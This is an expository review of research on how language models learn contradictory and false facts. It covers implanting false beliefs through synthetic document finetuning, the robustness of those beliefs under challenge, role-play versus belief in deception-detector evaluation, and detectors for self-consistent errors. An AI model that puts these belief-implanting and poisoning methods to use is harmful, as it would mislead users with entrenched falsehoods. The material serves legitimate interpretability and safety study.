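In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied contradictions about facts that follow no rule, such as where a person went to university, unlike mathematical errors, which can follow one. They invented 2,000 people and wrote one biography for each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that contradicted the first about the person's university or employer. One document might say that Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm and another that he attended the University of Ohfgrgr. Because the names are nonsense, the models can't have learned anything about these places before.

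Pham and colleagues then further trained four existing models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on these biographies. For the people with two biographies, each model completed a prompt with the second version in 486 to 503 of the 1,000 cases. The models had almost no overall preference when both answers had equal support and nothing connected either one to other knowledge.

To find where the conflict arises, the team used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They compared each model with a copy trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty about the answer rose at the same rate in both versions until about layer 40. After that, it became almost complete in the copy without conflicts but fell in the original. The other three models followed a similar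 pattern near their last layers.

Pham and colleagues also used activation patching. They copied the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, from the model without conflicts into the other model. At the most effective layer, this switched 21 to 67 percent of answers from the second version to the first. The most effective layers were again near the end of the network.

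Amplifying a few attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, worked better. The researchers chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the first version of the fact and multiplied their output by five, which switched 84 to 99 percent of answers. They found no set of heads that handled conflicts in general. They tentatively conclude that different components retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

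The same methods worked less well when the training texts concerned real subjects. Amplifying heads switched 48 to 78 percent of answers, and patching a single layer switched at most 43 percent. A model has usually been trained on the real answers in many other contexts, and fewer of its heads supported only one answer. Pham and colleagues warn that conflicts added by further training may differ from those that arise during initial training on web text.

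### Style and source

Two conflicting claims can influence a model unequally even when the same number of training documents support each. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts, and five in another style gave different ones. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B further on all the texts and checked which set of facts it assigned a higher probability.

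| Styles compared | All facts | Dates of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Correct spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |

The model favoured facts from formal, correctly spelled texts, most clearly for dates of birth. But the difference between kinds of fact depends on the wording of the test. When the test sentences were in the style of a novel, the model preferred the newspaper version for only 57.0 percent of birth dates but for 83.5 percent of university subjects. Its overall preference for newspapers hardly changed, at 64.8 percent.

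Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of their data. They tested this by attributing some biographies to two sets of invented newspapers, using openings such as "According to" and the newspaper's name. For one group of people, texts without a source supported the first set nine times out of ten. For another group, each set supplied one biography, with no other evidence. The model came to prefer the first set's claims about the second group as well. When the texts without a source supported both sets equally, it had no preference.

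The same method removed the preference for newspaper style when support was evenly divided, and reversed it when support favored the novels nine to one. An earlier experiment with artificial data, reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), had a similar result. The model relied on a tag attached to definitions when the tag predicted their reliability 95 percent of the time, and ignored the tag when it was right only 50 percent of the time.

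A model may therefore be more likely to learn a false claim when the claim appears in a source that is right about most other things. An outdated copy of a Wikipedia article agrees with other texts about nearly everything except the few facts that have changed, so it could influence what the model learns about those facts more than a careless forum post with the current answer. Nobody seems to have tested this on real web data.

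### False statements in the same documents

Style and source are only indirect signs that a text is reliable. A false statement in a document could also be a sign that others will follow. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that keeping track of truth therefore helps a model predict text. For instance, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a text has said that the moon landing was a hoax.

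They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles whose events were already labeled for whether they happened. About 2.1 percent of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be certain-false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high.

But these labels identify false statements only roughly, because they record whether the article presents an event as real. A correct report that a minister did *not* resign can contain a "certain-false" event. The result shows that events presented as not having happened occur together in news articles. False claims plausibly cluster too, for instance on conspiracy websites, but these figures don't measure that.

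The benefit of tracking truth is easier to calculate in an artificial case. Suppose every training text has two statements. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both have random answers. A model that can tell from the first statement which kind of text it is reading can reduce its average loss on the second by up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This benefit is 1 bit when half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Even the smaller benefit affected training. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer trained on texts of which 99 percent were true memorized the individual facts within 1,000 batches. Its activations clearly separated true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At around the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer when the preceding statement was false.

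Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, reacts similarly to false statements. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones partly reversed this drop.

In the artificial data, however, the "true" answer is the most frequent one for each subject, and the false answers are random. A model trained this way could learn to treat a widely copied error as true and the rare correction as false. Clustering would help the model reject the error only if the texts containing the error also made other claims the model had learned were wrong.

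### The order of training

The order in which conflicting claims appear in training could matter as much as how often each appears, especially for superseded facts. Zhao and Zhu repeated their comparison of date order and shuffled order with four pairs of models, each pair with its own invented population. Updating a fact took 44 to 52 percent fewer steps with date order than with shuffled order.

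Learning a newer fact doesn't necessarily erase the older one. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned one fact and then ten others. Whether they could still answer questions about the first fact depended mainly on how they learned the later ones. Training on varied examples of the later facts preserved the first fact better than training on repeated statements of them. Even after a model had stopped answering with the first fact, it could still assign a higher probability to a sentence stating that fact than it did before learning it.

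Models may also retain information about when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on six sets of data in succession and found that the order could be read from its internal activations. This trace remained after thirty more passes through a mixture of the data. In principle, a model could use it to choose the answer it learned later, but the experiment doesn't show that any model does so. Ordinary training also mixes old and new documents, so the last version a model sees may not be the current one.

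### From arithmetic to a date of birth

The preference for correct mathematics probably doesn't carry over to isolated facts. A model can work out a new multiplication from others it has learned, but not a stranger's date of birth. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, call such facts atomic because none follows from the others. The right date is as arbitrary as a wrong one, so the regularity that may favour correct arithmetic is missing. The almost even split between Pham and colleagues' contradictory biographies fits this explanation.

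Models also learn atomic facts in stages. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, a model with 44 million parameters first learned which answers were common overall, such as frequent birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued before it began to connect answers to individual people. The plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then learned facts about the rarest people more slowly. A model may therefore have learned neither of two conflicting dates for a rarely mentioned person, and its answer may reflect what is common among other people.

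Another reason for caution is that Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which have far more than 3 billion parameters and learn from much more varied text. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model would apply a false date to related questions. Unlike a false algebra rule, which gives answers to any number of new problems, a false date of birth implies little beyond a person's age at various events.

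The effect of splitting the wrong answers among different mistakes does carry over, because it depends only on how a model uses probabilities to choose an answer. Suppose 100 documents give someone's date of birth and 40 are right. The other 60 could contain 12 different mistakes, five times each, or they could all copy the same mistake. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right date a probability of 40 percent in both cases.

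If the model chooses each date as a whole, greedy decoding always gives the right date when the mistakes differ and always gives the wrong one when they are all the same. At temperature 0.5, the model gives the right date about 84 percent of the time in the first case and 31 percent in the second.

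## False facts taught through synthetic documents

To test whether a model reasons with an error it has learned, a false baking temperature works better than a false date of birth because it also affects recipes, oven settings, safety rules and repair bills. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). They also taught 23 other falsehoods and tested how far each spread into the model's other answers.

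The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trains an existing model further on many generated documents that all present a chosen claim as true. They then measured each claim's belief depth, which is how closely it resembles the model's ordinary knowledge in related tasks, under challenge, and in internal activations.

### Teaching a model 24 falsehoods

For each claim, the team started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. The cake description includes other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and adding boiling water and a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter. A language model then planned many types of documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, wrote 40,000 of them and revised them. They averaged about 500 tokens, so the documents for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to produce.

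The team trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually teaching it one claim at a time. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. To reduce this further, the team began each synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model received as input but was not trained to predict. The model could then learn to write about the claim after the marker without raising it everywhere else.

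The claims fall into four groups, from the most plausible to the least.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed in December 2024 |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
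| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square |

The cake claim counts as egregious, since the model must have learned from a great many recipes that contradict it.

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two methods that need less computation. The first put the falsehood in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 versions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, a program that changes the weights in one layer to attach a new answer to a subject, such as 450°F to cake baking. AlphaEdit can only handle short statements, so the team broke each description into single-sentence facts.

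### From a direct question to a maintenance estimate

The simplest test asks the model outright what temperature to use for a cake. A model could pass it by repeating one memorized sentence.

Three further tests approach the claim indirectly. In the first, the model completes a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven, where a model that accepted the claim might set the default to 450°F. In the second, it answers a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, which is the most remote from the claim, it roughly estimates a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens may wear out sooner, so a model that reasons with the claim should expect to replace them more often. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false version of the claim or the true one, and the team excluded ambiguous responses.

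With both finetuning and prompting, the model applied most of the claims in all three tests, although it applied egregious claims less reliably in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed. It often changed one aspect of a claim but not its implications, so a model could learn the new answer to a question and still reason from the old one.

The estimates are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. One of the taught claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, which a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. When the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of American graduate programmes combining psychology and finance, the finetuned model cited this discovery as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model estimated $23 million and the edited one $23.4 million. But the finetuned model did not use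 the discovery in its arithmetic. The model multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and a tuition fee of $64,350, adjusted for dropouts, and added $12.7 million for research partnerships.

The judge for this test is instructed to check whether the response treats specific false details as real. The claim doesn't have to change the estimate. A model could therefore do well just by mentioning the claim too often, which this kind of training encourages. In one example, a question about careers in healthcare policy led to a mention of Relyvrio, a drug from another of the taught claims. The web pages and the marker reduced these unprompted mentions, but the final models still mentioned the taught subjects somewhat more often than the original model. The practical tasks are better evidence, because a program for an oven has to set a temperature.

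### Challenge, debate and longer reasoning

Prompted models applied the false claims about as readily as finetuned ones, but gave them up much more easily. One test used an instruction stating that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The instruction greatly reduced agreement with the false claim in prompted models, but only slightly in finetuned ones.

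The Kansas claim shows the difference between the prompted and finetuned models. In August 2022, 59 percent of voters rejected the amendment, but in the synthetic documents it passed 52 to 48. The researchers showed each model an answer containing the false result, said it came from another model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model gave the correct result. The finetuned model questioned a detail about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

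The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against each claim over four turns. The finetuned models usually kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent. In the Kansas debate, the opponent objected that such a narrow win could hardly have had immediate legal effects, and the finetuned model explained this away with more details from the false story. The prompted model eventually admitted that its account was problematic. However, in the published debate with the finetuned model, the opponent challenged only the story's logic and never gave the real result, which a user who knew it would probably have mentioned.

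Showing the finetuned model a document reduced its agreement with the false claim more than arguing did. When the model appeared to search the web and received a detailed account of the truth, its agreement fell substantially. Slocum and colleagues then tested the reverse by giving the original model a search result that supported the falsehood. For most kinds of claim, the original model moved about as far from its correct answer as the finetuned model had moved from the false one, so the taught claims were not unusually weak. Ahmed and colleagues also found that models readily follow documents in the prompt.

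The team taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and prompted it to look for contradictions. To make it think for longer, they asked it to use up to 30 steps, to imagine that it had a full working day, or to use a fixed number of tokens. None of these methods consistently reduced agreement with the falsehoods. In one case the model wrote that 350°F was common advice, compared the two temperatures and answered with the false one, 450°F.

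The model changed sides during its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the claim was egregious and towards the falsehood if the claim was plausible. The team limited the reasoning to 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. Models that benefit from much longer reasoning might do better, and Slocum and colleagues accept that future training could teach models to question what they have learned.

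The synthetic documents were all in English, but the finetuned model gave the false answers just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. This is strong evidence that the model had learned more than a sequence of words.

### Inside the model

A model might learn to state a falsehood while its activations still mark the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, such as whether an airline is a company. They applied it to the taught claims and the facts those claims contradict. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

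The probe did the same for claims that were only in the system prompt, even though models abandoned many of those claims when challenged. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief, since it may only show which version of a fact the model is currently using.

A stricter test looked for any consistent difference between taught falsehoods and truths. The team taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts it had not been taught. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe recognised most of the taught falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff.

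Most taught falsehoods thus left some trace in the model, though not necessarily one of disbelief. The team found that the probe responded to features associated with false statements, hypothetical scenarios and things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style. The 20 true facts were included to rule out such explanations, because the model had learned them from synthetic documents too. This control may be incomplete, since a writer has less reason to call a true fact surprising.

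### Copies, paraphrases and varied documents

To test whether repetition alone could produce these results, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were by changing the number of different instructions used to generate them. In the least varied set, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the original description.

Training on paraphrases was enough to make the false claim stable under direct questioning, where the model repeated it about as reliably as models trained on more varied text. Greater variety helped a great deal on questions that required the model to apply the claim elsewhere.

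One likely reason is that every paraphrase has the baking temperature as its topic, while a varied collection can also include documents on other subjects that use the temperature in passing. To predict such a document, a model has to connect the claim with those subjects. However, the original descriptions included implications of the claims, so some of the documents may have stated the same consequences covered by the tests. The model could then recall a consequence instead of inferring it. Coding tasks are less open to this objection because they look very different from the training documents.

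Exact copies would probably do even worse than paraphrases, as they did in the Hubble experiments. Slocum and colleagues did not train a model on 40,000 copies of a single text, but they repeated smaller varied collections while keeping total training constant. For plausible claims, they could use substantially fewer different documents without weakening the belief.

The model needed more varied documents to learn egregious claims. One such claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" in their code and that reviewers then skip what follows. On open questions, the model agreed with this claim 50 percent of the time after training on 2,000 different documents, each used about 20 times, and 80 percent of the time after training on 40,000 different documents.

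The team also changed the documents in other ways.

| Change to the documents | Effect on the model's agreement with the claim |
|---|---|
| Removing inconsistencies with the original description | Large increase |
| Restating the claim more clearly and directly | Large increase |
| Making the documents look more realistic | Much smaller effect |
| Citing real institutions, invented ones or none | No difference |
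| Replacing technical language with everyday language | Lower on some tests |
| Adding a warning that the document is false | Lower only for egregious claims |

Credibility may matter mainly when sources give different answers. This would explain why it had only a small effect here, while style and source mattered in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Their training data contained two competing answers, and the source could influence which one the model learned. In the synthetic documents, every source supports the same answer.

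The warnings had surprisingly little effect. When asked whether it should trust a document with such a warning, the model easily recognised that the document was false, but training on these documents still taught it the more plausible claims. Being able to judge a text when asked evidently doesn't stop a model from learning the text's contents.

Models usually came to agree with the false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. The less plausible claims required more documents, and agreement with them kept increasing as more were added.

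### Why implausible claims stay brittle

The model that had been taught an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Egregious claims also failed when the model had to choose the more likely of two full descriptions, one of the true world and one of the false. Neither finetuning nor prompting made it choose the false one often. Prior plausibility, measured as the probability the original model assigned to the false answers in multiple-choice questions, explained about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted success less well.

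The good results for events after the training cutoff warrant caution for different reasons. Most of these claims deny a surprising event that did happen, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the original model often already favoured the false version. The scores also count only questions that the model answered. On direct questions about these events, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned model about a fifth of the time.

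In tests on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models agreed with the taught claims at least as much as smaller ones. GPT-4.1 agreed especially strongly. It learned the claims from synthetic conversations because OpenAI doesn't offer training on plain documents. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Finetuning may also make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, taught individual false facts to copies of Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 documents for each. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional. The original model distinguished real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts and from names the researchers had invented, but the finetuned copies lost much of this ability.

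If training makes a model more likely to treat anything as real, its acceptance of the taught claim is partly a side effect. Another of their measurements suggests this side effect is limited. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words still appeared when a finetuned copy processed falsehoods it had not been taught, but not when it processed the falsehood it had been taught.

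### Is the model playing a role?

Chat models readily take on characters, so a finetuned model might only be acting as if the taught claim were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They had hoped to use synthetic documents to give models known beliefs, so that researchers could tell when a model contradicted what it believed. They concluded that the method doesn't remove the uncertainty about what a model believes. Checking whether the training worked requires the same tests of belief as for any other model, and a model that plays a role consistently could pass many of them.

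Their own experiments show how hard it can be to distinguish the two. When a system prompt gave Google's Gemini a fictional role, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again once the researchers told it to stop role-playing. But when the prompt told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues suggest that a plausible prompt may change what a model believes about itself, while an implausible one leads it to play a role. They did not run these tests on models trained with synthetic documents.

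Slocum and colleagues had made comparisons that bear on the objection. When they instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it gave the false answer to direct questions but did poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They also placed models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. On subtle claims and claims about past events, the model told to pretend agreed with the falsehood much less often than the finetuned one.

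For the third comparison, they trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt stated that the claim was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. So learning to pretend the claim was true had a different result from learning the claim from documents.

These results make deliberate pretence unlikely for the more plausible claims. But the model could still be playing a role that it took on without being told to and that no instruction has yet made it drop. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* (Lucassen, 2025) answers this kind of puzzle by saying that models lack clear-cut beliefs and have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". Smith and colleagues likewise attribute a belief to a model only as far as doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

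On that view, a role that persisted in every setting would hardly differ from a belief. The objection matters most where the behaviour changes between settings, as with the inverse cube law. Assuming that the model believes in inverse cube gravity is a poor way to predict what it will do when asked to check a text. Smith and colleagues also note that conversation alone provides little evidence of belief, because a chat model's assertions and actions are both text. A model operating a real oven would provide better evidence if it set the temperature to 450°F.

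### Claims supplied in the prompt

Training a separate model for every false claim takes a lot of compute, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a labelled part of its prompt. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it supported. They then supplied facts that were not in the training data and checked whether the models used them as their own knowledge and did not mention the prompt.

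On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time. The figure rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after training on 10,000. A version trained on about 1,000 facts also came close to models finetuned on the individual claims when estimating quantities or working out consequences, except on questions about events after the training cutoff.

Claims supplied in the prompt held up less well when users objected. In this test, a user first asks whether the claim is accurate, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally says they have checked authoritative references. The supplied claims withstood these objections better than they did in the original model, but not as well as claims that a model had learned from its own set of documents. Further training to stop the model from citing the prompt narrowed this gap but did not close it.

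The Jacobian lens did not detect this difference. Words meaning "false" were about as rare for a claim supplied in the prompt as for one learned through finetuning. The standard probe used by Slocum and colleagues also missed it, classifying prompted claims as true even though models soon abandoned them. These internal measurements therefore can't replace challenging the model. Sutradhar and Roger also say that behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a supplied claim or is going along with it, particularly when the claim is about the model's own situation.

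### How a natural error differs

The conditions in these experiments are far more favourable to a falsehood than the web usually is. Half of the finetuning documents supported a single claim. The same 20 million tokens would make up only one in 750,000 of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. The synthetic documents also came at the end of training, and text seen late in training was easier to extract in the Hubble experiments. The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents therefore can't be used to estimate how many web pages it takes for a model to learn an error.

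Natural errors also compete with more correct text. A baking myth on the web would appear alongside an enormous number of ordinary recipes, whereas the finetuning data contained few, if any, pages arguing that cakes need 350°F. People who repeat a myth also leave out or change details, while the researchers made their documents specific and consistent to strengthen the belief. However, if few people write about a topic, a model may learn a natural error about it before learning any correct answer, while synthetic documents usually have to overcome a correct answer the model has already learned.

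The importance of variety suggests that a natural error could become a coherent belief if many different kinds of text support it. Almost no text describes how "vegetative electron microscopy" works or what it is good for, so a model has little to connect the phrase with. Old news about a former prime minister is much more like the varied synthetic documents, because thousands of articles on budgets, summits and elections mention the person in passing as prime minister. A model could learn both the outdated fact and its implications from them. Slocum and colleagues tested only falsehoods they had taught, so this remains a prediction about errors that models pick up on their own.

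## Trivia errors repeated in every sample

Tan and colleagues measured how often models repeat errors they picked up on their own, which experiments that teach models falsehoods don't measure. They used two sets of questions, TriviaQA for general knowledge and SciQ for science. They separated self-consistent errors, in which all 16 sampled answers are wrong and mean the same thing, from errors that varied between samples.

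### Larger models don't make fewer of them

The team tested five Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 chat models with 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

The number of errors repeated in every sample can stay the same as models get larger, even if the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's errors and assign higher probability to others. Even a moderate rise in a wrong answer's probability can make it appear in every sample.

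Outdated answer keys may also keep the number of self-consistent errors high. TriviaQA dates from 2017, and some of its reference answers are no longer true. A model that gives the current answer to one of those questions every time is marked as making a self-consistent error, and improving the model cannot remove it. Tan and colleagues found only one mistake in 300 automatic grades, but their check mainly tests whether the grading program applied the key correctly.

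### Why semantic entropy misses them

Semantic entropy is the detector that Farquhar and colleagues developed for arbitrary errors. It draws several answers to a question (ten in this experiment) and groups them by meaning. In its simplest form, it then computes

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 between three meanings give an entropy of 1.03, and ten answers with the same meaning give zero. The detector treats high entropy as a sign of error.

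For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, none can have higher entropy than a correct answer, and they can only tie with correct answers that also never vary. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it equals half the share of correct answers that never vary. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92 percent of correct answers never vary, and even 100 percent would give only 0.5. The AUROC can be slightly higher in practice, for instance if the detector's samples for an error include a stray answer.

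In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) also conclude that detection in general picks up consistency, not correctness. When they examined how answers depend on the prompt, they found over 50 percent inconsistency on benchmarks such as the medical test Med-HALT. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted might therefore disappear if the questions were reworded.

### Probes and a second model

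Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other kinds of detector. One averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Another asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true". The third is a probe on the model's activations at the last token. For each model, they built one dataset with only self-consistent errors and another with only varying ones, each with the same number of errors and correct answers.

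The table gives the range of AUROC across four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Mistral 12B) and both question sets.

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
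| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-set probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The probes did best, so the activations carry some information about self-consistent errors that isn't in the answers themselves. But each probe was trained on the same kind of error it was tested on, which made detection easier than it would be in practice.

The last row adds a verifier, a second model that reads the question and the first model's answer without writing an answer of its own. A separate probe reads the verifier's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

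score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe.

The team chose the weight λ using validation data. Qwen2.5 14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama 3.1 70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5 14B.

Large verifiers probably help mostly because they have learned more of the answers. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a probe on the model itself scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the score to 0.836 if it was another Qwen and 0.845 if it was a Llama. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen raised it to 0.869, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. Using a different family added about 0.01 at either size, while using a much larger model added over 0.03. The best weight for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen was 1, which means that the detector didn't use the original model at all.

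A second model can also judge an answer in words. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) calls errors that are consistent and confident "entrenched", and argues that only a judge with independent training can detect them. The results on TriviaQA give this claim limited support. For answers from Llama 3 8B, the best detector of each kind scored between 0.79 and 0.84, and a GPT-4o judge scored highest. For GPT-4o's own answers, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 0.65, no better than the methods based on samples or token probabilities.

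The stronger model's lower scores would be expected if more of its errors are self-consistent. Faulty answer keys could also lower the scores, because an accurate judge will approve a correct response that the key marks wrong.

### Is shared training data the cause?

Tan and colleagues do not determine what causes these errors, but they suggest misconceptions common in the training data or biases from later supervised training. Most models learn from much the same web text, so a widespread misconception should appear in several of them. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

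This is weaker evidence than it looks against a simple account in which models copy the same popular falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and presumably answers many of the questions correctly, and those correct answers count as a lack of overlap. Requiring the same answer in every sample also hides weaker similarities. If Llama gave the shared wrong answer with a probability of 70 percent, it would usually not give it in all 15 samples. An open question also has many possible wrong answers, so two unrelated models would hardly ever give the same one by chance. Even an overlap of 9.6 percent therefore suggests that some of these errors have a common source.

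The figure also limits how many of these errors faulty answer keys can explain. If the key was wrong and both models knew the true answer, both would give that answer every time and be marked wrong. Unless Llama often lacked knowledge that the smaller Qwen had, faulty keys can't account for much more than a tenth of Qwen's self-consistent errors.

Multiple-choice tests show much more agreement between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices among three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, and so did models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.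 A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

These figures are compatible with the 9.6 percent because they include only questions that both models got wrong, and each question has only a few wrong options. Models may also choose the same wrong option because it was written to look attractive, even if they never learned it from a false document. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on 46 difficult science questions, and it lists flawed questions and shared training biases as possible causes.

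Models can also learn a stable error from true text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama has strong ties to the city, so the two names often occur together in accurate documents. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as driven by association.

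About 16 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors met this test. They were concentrated among well-known subjects, making up 14 percent of answers about the most popular group and 1 percent of answers about the least popular.

Existing detectors had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. Training the model to decline such questions also worked badly. It refused 33 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the other errors.

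Cheang and colleagues did not test whether models repeat these errors in every sample, but strong associations could plausibly cause repeated answers. Such associations don't explain the small overlap between Qwen and Llama, because models trained on similar text should learn both similar associations and similar misconceptions. Differences in how developers select the text, or in later training, may determine which associations lead to errors.

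### Reasoning and repeated wrong answers

Reasoning before answering could expose an error or make the model settle on it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so model size and training data can't explain a difference between them. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode at temperature 0.6. The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

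For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, drawn at random, are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular answer a. If four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two are different, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. The table shows the average for each set.

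| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

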